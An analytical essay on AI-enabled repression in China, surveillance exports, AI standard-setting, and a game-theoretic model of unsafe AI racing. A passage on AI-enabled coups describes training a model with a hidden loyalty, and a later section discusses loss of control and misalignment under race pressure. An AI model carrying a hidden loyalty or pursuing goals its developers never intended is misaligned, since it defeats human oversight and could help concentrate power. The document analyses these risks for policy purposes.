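Anthropic counts automated repression among the main dangers of a Chinese lead in AI, although a government that wants AI mainly to control its own people may not need the world's best models. Automated repression is surveillance, censorship and coercion in which AI does work that once needed many human enforcers. As software takes over the watching and deciding, a state can detect a private remark and punish the speaker with few people involved. A street camera is ordinary surveillance if an officer still has to watch the screen, recognise a face and decide what to do. A filter that deletes posts about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre but leaves their writers alone is only censorship, though it can be part of a larger system.

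### Why rulers have needed people

Anthropic argues that dependence on human enforcers has always limited the reach of authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. A secret police force can open only so many letters and follow so many people, and enforcers can also refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Most refusals are quieter, as when an officer deliberately loses a file or warns a neighbour.

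AI loosens the first limit as soon as it can do any of the work cheaply. The second is harder to remove, because a ruler who needs 10,000 officers to make arrests still depends on their loyalty. Partial automation can weaken this limit, though, because a small, well-paid police force is easier to keep loyal than a large one, and software can monitor the officers.

### Xinjiang

The best-documented case is Xinjiang, in north-western China, where the state began mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Muslims in about 2017. Police there used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The fullest technical account is *China's Algorithms of Repression* by Human Rights Watch, which obtained a copy of the phone app that connected officers to the platform. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineered the app to find out what it collected and which behaviour it treated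 as suspicious.

Machines collected much of the platform's data. It drew on cameras (some with facial recognition), devices that logged nearby phones and computers, checkpoints, and electricity records. Officials also collected a great deal in person. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 of them to visit homes regularly, record details such as blood type, and ask about relatives abroad.

The platform then flagged people for officers to investigate if they used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to someone else or left their home area without permission. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treated avoiding the front door as a warning sign. Most of the rules that Human Rights Watch could see were simple conditional statements that programmers could have written decades ago, such as an instruction to investigate if a car's driver was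 not its registered owner. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may have been more sophisticated than the app.

Leaked police bulletins suggest that officials who reviewed the platform's flags usually agreed with them. One bulletin, obtained by the ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, says the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in a single week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, they put a further 2,096 under preventative surveillance and listed 5,508 as people they could not deal with for the time being. Some of those 5,508 had disappeared, and others had died and someone else was using their identity cards. Of the 18,485 people officials acted against, 89% lost their freedom. China's embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication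 and fake news" and described the camps as vocational training centres, but experts consulted by the ICIJ judged the documents authentic.

A second leak contains reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for only about a tenth of the people on the list, and accused none of that group of violence. Police and other officials made the decisions, apparently without courts or prosecutors.

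Human officials also did the coercing, and one of them described it to Human Rights Watch. At first they arrested people they accused of links to terrorism. Once they had quotas, they began picking up drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they thought lazy. Later many officials stopped trying, though the official wasn't sure whether this was out of conscience or tiredness. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields, wait for him to say yes and enter that in the app.

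This human check worked, but too late to help people already in the camps. Better technology could weaken it. The app made shirking riskier by recording an officer's location with each report and scoring officials on how well they completed their tasks. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that police had orders to follow the platform without question, even though early versions misidentified people or wrongly classed them as high risk.

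Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an example of repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve. The evidence partly supports this, but the computerised system there created an enormous amount of work for people, and its main effect on the enforcers was to supervise them. Human Rights Watch compares the restrictions on movement to those under Mao Zedong, whose government enforced them without computers. The newer system could stop some people from travelling while letting others travel to work, so the state could keep strict control without giving up a modern labour market.

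### Facial recognition and protest

Events in Xinjiang can't show whether AI reduces dissent, because so much else happened there at once. Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to measure the effect across China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

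When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Testing whether the AI then reduces unrest is harder. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as if it causes protests. The economists got around this with the weather, which affects whether people come out on the streets but has nothing to do with what the police bought last year. They used weather records, and whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day, to predict when a place was likely to have unrest. Then they asked whether the same favourable weather produced less of it in places with more police AI. In simplified form, their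 equation is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (weather × AI) + controls,

where AI is the stock that the police had already bought. The controls remove fixed differences between prefectures and changes that affect all of them at once. All three main quantities are in standard deviations from their average. In the baseline estimate *b* is about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23. So a one-unit improvement in protest weather raises unrest by 0.92 units in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, and by 0.69 in one with a standard deviation more. The AI removes about a quarter of the effect. Together with high-resolution cameras it removes more than half, whereas cameras alone make no clear difference.

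The baseline result is fairly weak, significant only at the 10% level, though it is significant at the usual 5% level once the economists control for population. Prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so those that bought more may differ in other ways. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no significant effect on unrest. That makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run or technologically keen local governments. News reports are an imperfect count of protests, but the pattern was similar for types of unrest that differ in political sensitivity.

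A year after police departments bought facial-recognition AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. AI was replacing some of the people the state relied on. This was a side result, but it is the most direct evidence on human enforcers. The economists don't conclude that AI is the main source of China's political stability, and they didn't test whether the remaining officers became less able to refuse orders.

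The same study also found that companies that won a police contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for commercial customers. This was probably because the contracts gave them money and access to government data. Repression may therefore have helped China's AI industry grow, which complicates the idea that a lead in AI comes before repression.

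### What language models have added

All of this used technology that predates the current generation of AI. For newer systems, the main source is the report by Ryan and colleagues at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank founded by the Australian government. They used procurement documents, police announcements, job advertisements and state media. These sources show what officials want and what companies are selling, but both groups have reasons to exaggerate, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the abilities they describe may be marketing or propaganda.

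The evidence is strongest on censorship. AI now does much of the online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds. Chinese law makes companies censor their own users, so Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built censorship tools that they sell to smaller firms. But Ryan and colleagues read more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that companies still need people to recognise satire, coded language and sudden changes in what is politically sensitive. They also need people to review material in Uyghur and Tibetan.

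Chatbots also censor. A national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on forbidden topics, and an accompanying test set lists "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), a CIVICUS interview with Ryan, uses "informational gaslighting" for a subtler practice, in which a model reshapes information without the user noticing. This censorship is serious, but it becomes repression in the full sense only when it leads to action against the person asking.

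Police began using language models more recently. In 2020, before these models were common, a police system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. In February 2025, the city announced that it had added DeepSeek's R1 model to help process its data, and many local police forces made similar announcements that year. Ryan and colleagues think these uses are still at an early stage. Language models probably help police most by combining reports, camera alerts and other records that used to sit in separate offices.

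Prosecutors in Shanghai use AI that reviews evidence and recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. Defence lawyers cannot examine the model. If it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a superior. Prosecutors can still choose leniency, but few are likely to do so often when it requires paperwork and leaves a record, especially since China's courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

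Taken together, these sources suggest roughly this division of labour:

| Step | Work that software does | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Camera footage, phone locations, online posts | Home visits and phone searches, at least in Xinjiang up to 2019 |
| Flagging people | Face matches, crowd alarms, known banned material | Satire, coded speech, some minority languages |
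| Deciding | Evidence reviews, advice on arrest and sentence | Final approval, often under pressure to agree |
| Coercing | Deleting posts, sending alerts to checkpoints | Arresting, interrogating and guarding |

Software has taken over most of the first step outside Xinjiang and a growing share of the next two. Physical coercion still requires people, so it would matter if enough police refused to carry it out. During the 2022 protests against Covid-19 lockdowns, the authorities tracked down people who had covered their faces and never met a police officer, but officials then went to their homes to warn them.

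### Would a Chinese lead bring more of it?

Jeffrey Ding shares Anthropic's concern about surveillance, but writes in ChinAI that it is "a big leap" from China keeping pace in AI to entrenched repression around the world. Evidence from inside China partly supports his caution. The Xinjiang platform ran largely on simple rules, and the police studied in *AI-tocracy* bought facial recognition that any advanced country could have built. R1 was behind the best American models when police forces adopted it in 2025. A government can use whatever model it has on its own people, even if a foreign company has a better one.

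China's ability to automate repression depends on how capable its own models are, which the American lead affects only indirectly. The United States can widen its lead by slowing China down or by speeding itself up. If chip controls slow Chinese labs, they also delay any new tool of repression that depends on better models, perhaps by a year or more. If American labs move faster instead, the lead grows but the Chinese police get their tools no later than before, and might get them sooner because Chinese labs learn from American models.

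A relative lead matters more where the target can be defended, as when the Chinese state tries to break into an exile's phone. The leaked Xinjiang bulletins include orders to track Uyghurs living abroad. If American models find and fix weaknesses in phones before Chinese models can exploit them, these exiles are safer. Most people inside China have no comparable defence, because the state can demand their data from the companies that hold it.

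Some forms of repression might still need models near the frontier, but a rough calculation suggests that reading everyone's private messages would not. Suppose 1.4 billion people each write or say about 5,000 words a day in messages and calls, or 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That makes roughly 10 trillion tokens a day. A fairly small model that uses 10 billion parameters per token needs about 20 billion arithmetic operations to read each token, so the whole job takes about 2 × 10²³ operations a day. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, so about 6,000 chips could do the reading, not counting the computation needed to turn speech into text. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia already has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. It could run a model ten times as large, though this would take up most of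 the site's capacity.

Neither the chip shortage nor a lag of several months would stop China from reading nearly everything it can intercept. Combining the data may be harder, since Ryan and colleagues think analysing and merging it across departments and localities is at least as complex as collecting it. Better models would help mainly with messages that current systems misunderstand, such as jokes, allusions and Uyghur slang. Most commercial Chinese models are too weak in minority languages to do this, because such small markets bring in little money. The state is now paying for specialised models, so China might not need a general lead at the frontier even for these messages.

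Predicting dissent is a better candidate. In *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, Yeung lists "predicting public demonstrations" among the current uses. The policing examples are more modest. A town in Shanghai ordered software to detect crowds as they form and raise an alarm, and city officials have said they want to prevent trouble before it starts. Identifying individual protesters in advance would be much harder because they are so rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 will help to organise a protest this year, which in China means 140,000 people. A model that identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 126,000 organisers and about 14 million other people. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would still leave about 11 innocent people flagged for each organiser correctly identified.

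A stronger model could lower the error rate further, but the authorities in Xinjiang showed that accuracy matters little to a state prepared to detain people on suspicion. A state that wants to avoid the disruption of mass detention would benefit more from accuracy, because it could put pressure on a few thousand potential organisers and leave everyone else alone. Most people might never notice. Repression of this kind would be cheaper than mass detention and easier to keep up for decades.

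The most dangerous ability would be repression without human enforcers. AI agents that can investigate a case, question a suspect online, freeze a bank account and write up the file would replace many of the remaining officials. Machines that could make arrests would replace most of the rest, although none of the systems documented here can do that. Anthropic's fear is most convincing here, because this kind of repression would require something close to transformative AI. A Chinese lead would probably bring it sooner. But an American lead would at best postpone it, since China would reach the same capability six months or two years later unless something else prevented it.

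### Surveillance and power in the United States

The same definition applies to democracies. American courts have used COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and researchers found serious racial disparities in its scores. Ryan and colleagues also mention predictive policing and automated welfare decisions that have harmed people in democracies. They think the crucial difference is intent, because such harms are usually the result of neglect in democracies but deliberate in China. That is broadly fair of the past, but a new government could have different intentions and would inherit the same software.

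A dispute in early 2026 showed how much already depends on the companies that supply the AI. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic went to court.

American agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers, often without a warrant. Until recently they lacked the staff to turn those records into a detailed picture of everyone's life. AI could remove that limit without any change in the law, so a promise to act lawfully gives less protection than it used to.

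An opinion piece in Geopolitical Monitor is more hopeful, arguing that the Trump administration has been unable to force a firm like Anthropic to "compromise its principles", whereas China's rules make its companies serve the Party. This is partly right, since a Chinese AI lab could hardly refuse the security services in public and then sue them. But a supplier's refusal, much like a soldier's, fails as a check if someone else will do the job. The Department of War had other suppliers, and it could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no company could object.

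The stronger defence of democracies is that courts, elections and a free press can stop a government from using these tools against its citizens. The history of policing offers some support. China's police took one of their guiding ideas, "intelligence-led policing", from British forces that developed it in the 1990s, yet Britain did not end up with anything like the repression in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody can hold the Chinese government to account for its surveillance because the country has no independent courts or free press.

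American institutions have also stopped a mass surveillance programme, although slowly. The National Security Agency had collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years when Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the programme was unlawful, and Congress ended it. The press and the courts needed an insider to expose the programme, and much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang also came from insiders. If AI systems replace the analysts and clerks who might leak or testify, the courts and the press will have less evidence. So the human check that Anthropic worries about losing in China also supports the institutions that are supposed to protect Americans.

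*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that advanced AI could remove that need even in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to have a hidden loyalty, which would persist as other institutions adopted the model and built on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might resist.

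No one has yet seized a country this way, but these scenarios fit the general mechanism, and a national lead does nothing to reduce the danger. If the United States were two years ahead of China, no foreign rival would have AI strong enough to expose or resist a coup attempt by the people in control of the best American systems. The danger would then depend largely on how many Americans had access to those systems. Three competing companies, with Congress and the courts also able to use their models, would be far safer than a single secret government project. Davidson and his co-authors therefore recommend sharing access among independent institutions, checking models for hidden loyalties and training them to refuse to help with a coup. Such training would give the models something like a soldier's ability to refuse, provided that the people in charge could not train it away.

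## Who sets the rules and standards for AI

Anthropic's case for a long American lead also rests on the claim that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for everyone else. This is called norm-setting, and it includes shaping the technical standards, laws, diplomatic texts and default behaviour that govern AI in other countries. People who worry about it often conflate four channels of influence that work quite differently. A country can act through the bodies that write technical standards, through diplomacy at the United Nations and elsewhere, through the built-in behaviour of the models people use, and through other countries' dependence on its chips and data centres. Having the best model helps a good deal with some of these channels but hardly at all with others.

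### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together. Companies can usually ignore these standards, but governments copy them into regulations and purchasing rules, which gives an advantage to companies whose products already comply. China has long pushed for international standards that match how its own products work, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019).

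Leaked documents showed in 2019 that three Chinese companies (ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom) had asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, to approve standards that would let different companies' surveillance systems, including facial recognition, work together. Human rights campaigners complained that the proposals read more like policy recommendations, as Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards* (2019) reported. Some technical rules are fairly neutral, such as how two cameras exchange images, but a rule that every system must record people's ethnicity would set policy. Developing countries are more likely than rich ones to adopt ITU standards as policy, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

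China's presence in these bodies has grown. GovAI's *China's Growing Influence over the Rules of the Digital Road* reports more Chinese submissions and more Chinese experts in leadership posts. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, blames the United States for pulling back, and says that Chinese officials now attend the key meetings in large numbers and vote as a bloc.

It's less clear how much China gains from this effort. *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda* (Mueller and Yoo, 2023) studies the most notorious Chinese proposal, "New IP", which Huawei brought to the ITU in 2019. It would have replaced or supplemented the Internet Protocol, which defines how computers package and address the data they send one another. The Financial Times reported that New IP would include tracking features and a "shut up command" for blocking communications, and many critics saw it as an attempt to build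 authoritarian control into the internet's foundations. The proposal failed in 2020 after several governments objected.

Mueller and Yoo think it was always likely to fail. The ITU has 193 member states, but it rarely decides technical standards by majority vote. Under both of its approval procedures, a single member state can stop a draft by opposing it. A bloc of friendly governments can outvote the objectors only if the dispute goes to the ITU's full standards assembly, which rarely happens and almost always involves tariffs or other policy matters. China couldn't easily change this. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards, which gives ITU standards much of their value. A standards body could lose its status as an international one if it stopped working by consensus. Even after the ITU approves a standard,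 companies can choose not to use it.

Mueller and Yoo also doubt the motive that critics attributed to Huawei. China already controls its own internet through licensing, state-run chokepoints, real-name registration and laws that hold companies responsible for what their users post, so it had little need to rebuild everyone else's. Most of New IP's features matched the networks that Chinese industrial policy called for, and Huawei stood to make money from them. Mueller and Yoo don't rule out a political motive, but they find an economic one equally plausible.

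This argument is strong for New IP and weaker for facial recognition. New IP threatened something nearly every network depends on, so many governments and companies had reason to fight it. A standard for linking police cameras threatens few of them, and the right to object is useful only if some delegation reads the draft and cares enough to object. AEI probably overrates bloc voting, but its complaint about American absence seems right.

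None of this depends much on who has the best model. A frontier lead counts for more when a standard spreads without going through a committee. In late 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside data and software. OpenAI and Google adopted it within months, and Chinese companies support it too. Anthropic didn't need a vote by an international standards body, because developers already wanted their tools to work with its models. This is about the best evidence that the leader writes the rules, though these rules only cover how software connects.

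### Diplomacy

China has been more active than the United States in proposing international agreements on AI. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, followed in 2024 by a plan to help other countries build AI capacity and in July 2025 by a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Alongside the 2025 plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. In testimony to a congressional commission, Cory (2026) described another Chinese-backed body, the World Data Organization, as an institutional turning point.

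Most UN texts on AI are not legally binding. They can still matter, because governments without AI laws may borrow the wording and because sponsors earn goodwill. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that the spread of Beijing's approach would make it easier for Chinese companies to export their models and more expensive for American companies to compete. Chinese rules, for instance, specify what data developers may train on, what their models may generate, and how to register a service before launch. If many countries copied those rules, Chinese companies would already know how to comply.

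Wong and Fedasiuk explain that China has so far used "safety" to mean mainly the safety of the regime. A think tank under China's industry ministry publishes an AI safety benchmark with a "sensitive politics" category, which includes territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. So a Chinese call for safe AI can refer to models that escape human control, models that give answers about Taiwan that Beijing rejects, or both. A foreign government can agree with the first concern without accepting the second, but only if the text of an agreement distinguishes between them.

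There is little evidence that this diplomacy has changed other countries' laws. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may have been more performance than substance, but argue that it still improves Beijing's reputation. The UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese one that July, both without a vote, so most governments apparently saw no need to choose between them.

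### The defaults inside a model

An AI model's developer decides which questions it refuses and which version of a disputed event it gives. Developers can influence users this way without a treaty, and most users never notice. Some of the political slant that Beijing requires of chatbots in China remains in models that people use abroad. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

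How far that slant spreads depends on who uses the models, and Chinese open-weight models have many users in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this use, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor chose Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise.

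These companies can buy the newest American models but still use Chinese ones that are roughly half a year behind, which is evidence that the best model doesn't necessarily win the market. For routine work, half a year of progress may hardly matter, while the price difference adds up over millions of requests. Open weights also let a company retrain the model on its own data.

A longer American lead would win these customers back only if Chinese models fell so far behind that their low price no longer made up for it. A lead of 18 or 24 months could do that, but a six-month lead hasn't. The two chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Building up open models seems more promising for setting norms, because it competes on the qualities that attracted these customers and could work in countries where Congress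 has no authority.

Models that are easy to modify also carry less political influence. Perplexity could remove the censorship from DeepSeek's R1 because the weights were open. But retraining takes skill and money, and few people will look for a slant they don't know is there. A slant matters little in a coding tool, since hardly anyone asks one about Taiwan. It is a bigger worry in a school chatbot in a country with few AI engineers, because pupils will ask the chatbot about history.

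The chairs also warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. That would be a real burden, but it would give Beijing limited leverage, because China can't switch off a model that runs on the customer's own computers, although it could stop releasing new ones. An American company that sells access to a closed model can cut a customer off the same day it decides to.

### Chips, data centres and cameras

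A hardware supplier has blunter power over the buyers who depend on it, because it can refuse to sell, attach conditions, or stop maintaining what it has sold. The United States already uses this power through its export controls. Under the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, the owner of a facility in Malaysia may now need a US licence because of who its customers are. The United States is therefore setting rules for other countries, although its power to do so comes more from its lead in chips than from its lead in models.

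China's main programme for exporting technology is the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of its Belt and Road infrastructure scheme. The programme has become a central channel for Beijing's dealings with developing countries on digital infrastructure and, increasingly, AI, according to DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026). China has had few advanced AI chips to spare, so the evidence on the effects of its exports comes mostly from telecoms networks and surveillance systems. By 2023, at least 80 countries were using Chinese police and surveillance technology, according to testimony from CNAS (2023), a Washington security think tank.

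*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that China is more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI. The study drew its data on deals largely from companies' own announcements and compared them with trade in other advanced products, such as robots. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such pattern when buying AI from the United States or other advanced products from China, so their purchases don't just reflect a general tendency to buy Chinese products.

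The purchases also coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, since a frightened government might buy cameras and pressure the courts in the same year for the same reason.

Some people who study the buyers support Yoo and Mueller's sceptical view that Chinese-built networks won't make a government authoritarian unless it was already heading that way. *The Beijing Effect* argues that governments in emerging economies ask for Chinese infrastructure and imitate Chinese data rules for their own reasons, including economic development and "data sovereignty", meaning control over data from their own territory. An essay in War on the Rocks similarly argues that local politics matters more than Chinese strategy in determining who wants the technology and how they use it. On this view, Chinese technology and data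 rules can spread mostly through buyers' demand, without a plan by Beijing to remake other countries.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* is the most direct test of what the equipment does. It examines whether 153 Huawei projects between 2000 and 2017 helped governments expand digital surveillance, shut down the internet, filter content, or go after people for what they had posted. Digital repression was rising in many places anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The study therefore uses generalised synthetic control, which draws on the record of countries without the equipment to estimate how repression would have developed in each recipient without Huawei. It measures the equipment's effect as the difference between that estimate and what actually happened.

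The effect of Huawei's equipment depended on the institutions a country already had. It led to more digital repression in autocracies but had no clear effect in democracies. CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, attributes the democratic result to constraints on the executive, backed up by civil society, the news media and popular protest. This is better evidence than either side of the argument had before, though the data stop before the current generation of AI, and no statistical method can fully rule out that rulers ordered the equipment because they were already planning a crackdown.

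People who disagree about whether Chinese technology spreads authoritarianism can still agree that exporting it does harm if it makes existing dictatorships better at repression. The sceptics look right that it doesn't turn democracies into dictatorships. The countries in between are the ones to worry about, because they still have some opposition to lose. *China's Chance to Lead* examines several datasets, including smart-city systems and Huawei's cloud and e-government deals, and finds that the main recipients are electoral autocracies, which hold elections but don't hold them fairly.

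Some governments copy China's rules as well as buying its equipment. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding the Digital Silk Road* discusses a Cambodian decree, modelled on China's firewall, for a gateway that would put the country's internet traffic under state control. Cambodia was not a liberal democracy before the decree, so the case doesn't refute Yoo and Mueller, but it suggests that a Chinese template can help a government already heading towards authoritarianism get there faster.

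A longer American lead in frontier models would do little about any of this. The systems in these studies use telecoms equipment and facial recognition that China can supply regardless of who leads at the frontier. An attractive alternative supplier, or help for the buying countries' courts and newspapers, would address the problem more directly.

### A leader that doesn't want global rules

On 19 November 2026 the US and Chinese presidents spoke about AI in Shenzhen, at the summit of the 21-economy Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate the technology. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quoted him calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said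 "we won't allow that to happen" about any regulation that would stifle AI.

Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the article describes no agreed safety mechanism. In July Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at an AI conference in Shanghai. At APEC he also announced $20 million for cooperation in areas such as digital technology and clean energy, a small sum compared with the billions that a single large data centre costs.

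The United States was ahead by most estimates, but its president told other Pacific leaders that he didn't want global rules, while China's president asked for them. This complicates the premise that the leading country writes the rules, because a lead may give a government the means to write them, but the government also has to want to.

The United States can prevent global AI rules by refusing to join them, even if it proposes none of its own. Most of the best models come from American companies, so a global agreement on frontier AI without Washington would miss most of what it was meant to govern. Without such an agreement, AI is governed by American law, the companies' own policies and whatever rules each importing country can enforce. The present American lead seems to give Washington more power to block global rules than to write them. A longer lead would increase its power to block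 them, but would produce democratic rules for the world only if a future administration wanted them.

Xi's call for coordination pleases developing countries and leaves Washington to take the blame if nothing happens. China gives up nothing until someone proposes a mechanism with inspections. Xi may also mean it, since an AI system that escaped human control would threaten the Communist Party as much as anyone else. Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to join the multilateral talks whatever China's motives are. They argue that other countries will otherwise settle the terms without Washington.

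The European Union can also set rules for AI companies because its market is large. Its developers trail those of the United States and China, but its AI Act of 2024 applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and few of them want to give up about 450 million customers.

### Countries on neither side

Most countries have neither frontier labs nor a market of that size. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) argues that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed. Some governments object in similar terms. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies. Canada is an American ally, and would presumably be one of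 the contented coalition members in Anthropic's good scenario.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, a study for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that no country apart from the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of AI, from chips to models, however much it spends. Other countries can manage their dependence by choosing suppliers, spreading the risk among them and bargaining over terms. Späth thinks many countries are making a mistake by trying to compete at the frontier, because they can get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs without building a frontier model of their own.

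A country following this advice might run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips in a local data centre, under its own privacy law. That works today, but BCG Henderson Institute (2026), a consultancy's research arm, warns that American and Chinese AI technologies are becoming less compatible and that other countries may have to pick a side sooner than they expect. If Chinese developers start designing their models mainly for Huawei's chips, mixing suppliers will get harder.

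The strategy also depends on what Späth calls a rubber-band dynamic, in which open models keep catching up with the frontier within months. Most of those open models are Chinese, and Washington is trying to hold their developers back by restricting distillation and chip exports. If it succeeds, the American lead will grow, and the best model that a government in Jakarta or Nairobi can run for itself will be a year or two out of date. The government could still rent a better one from an American company, but on that company's terms.

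## How a close race can make AI less safe

Fears about repression and rule-setting depend on which country leads, but a close race can be dangerous whoever leads. A developer with a rival just behind may cut its safety tests short or release a system it doesn't fully control, even if it intends no harm. The results range from a chatbot that helps criminals to a loss of control, in which people cannot stop an AI system from pursuing goals its developers never intended. Researchers call this mismatch between a system's goals and its developers' intentions misalignment.

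### A race between two teams

Most formal work on the problem goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

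A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or how much each minds the other winning. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can still win if it takes fewer precautions. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, it has to go just below *s* − Δ, because it must also make up for its lower capability. Its choice is then between two payoffs:

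- *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win
- just under *s* − Δ if it overtakes

Overtaking pays if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford precautions up to Δ/*e*, and if it takes any more, the follower will gamble. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

With *e* = 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to overtake. Winning would then be worth 0.05 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.25 × (1 − *e*)), so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.3. Winning would then be worth just under 0.3 to it, much more than the 0.1 it would get by letting the leader win.

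In this model, doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.5, and so does halving the enmity, *e*, to 0.4. A policy that doubled both the lead and the enmity would not make the leader any safer. This matters for export controls, which lengthen the American lead but also anger Beijing.

### What each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. In a two-team race, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses safety of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1, so strong teams are careful and weak ones gamble. If the teams don't even know their own capability, both choose μ/(2*e*), again up to 1. With *e* = 0.8, their formulas give these overall chances of disaster:

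| What the teams know | Skill matters less (μ = 0.8) | Skill matters more (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 70% | 27% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 35% |

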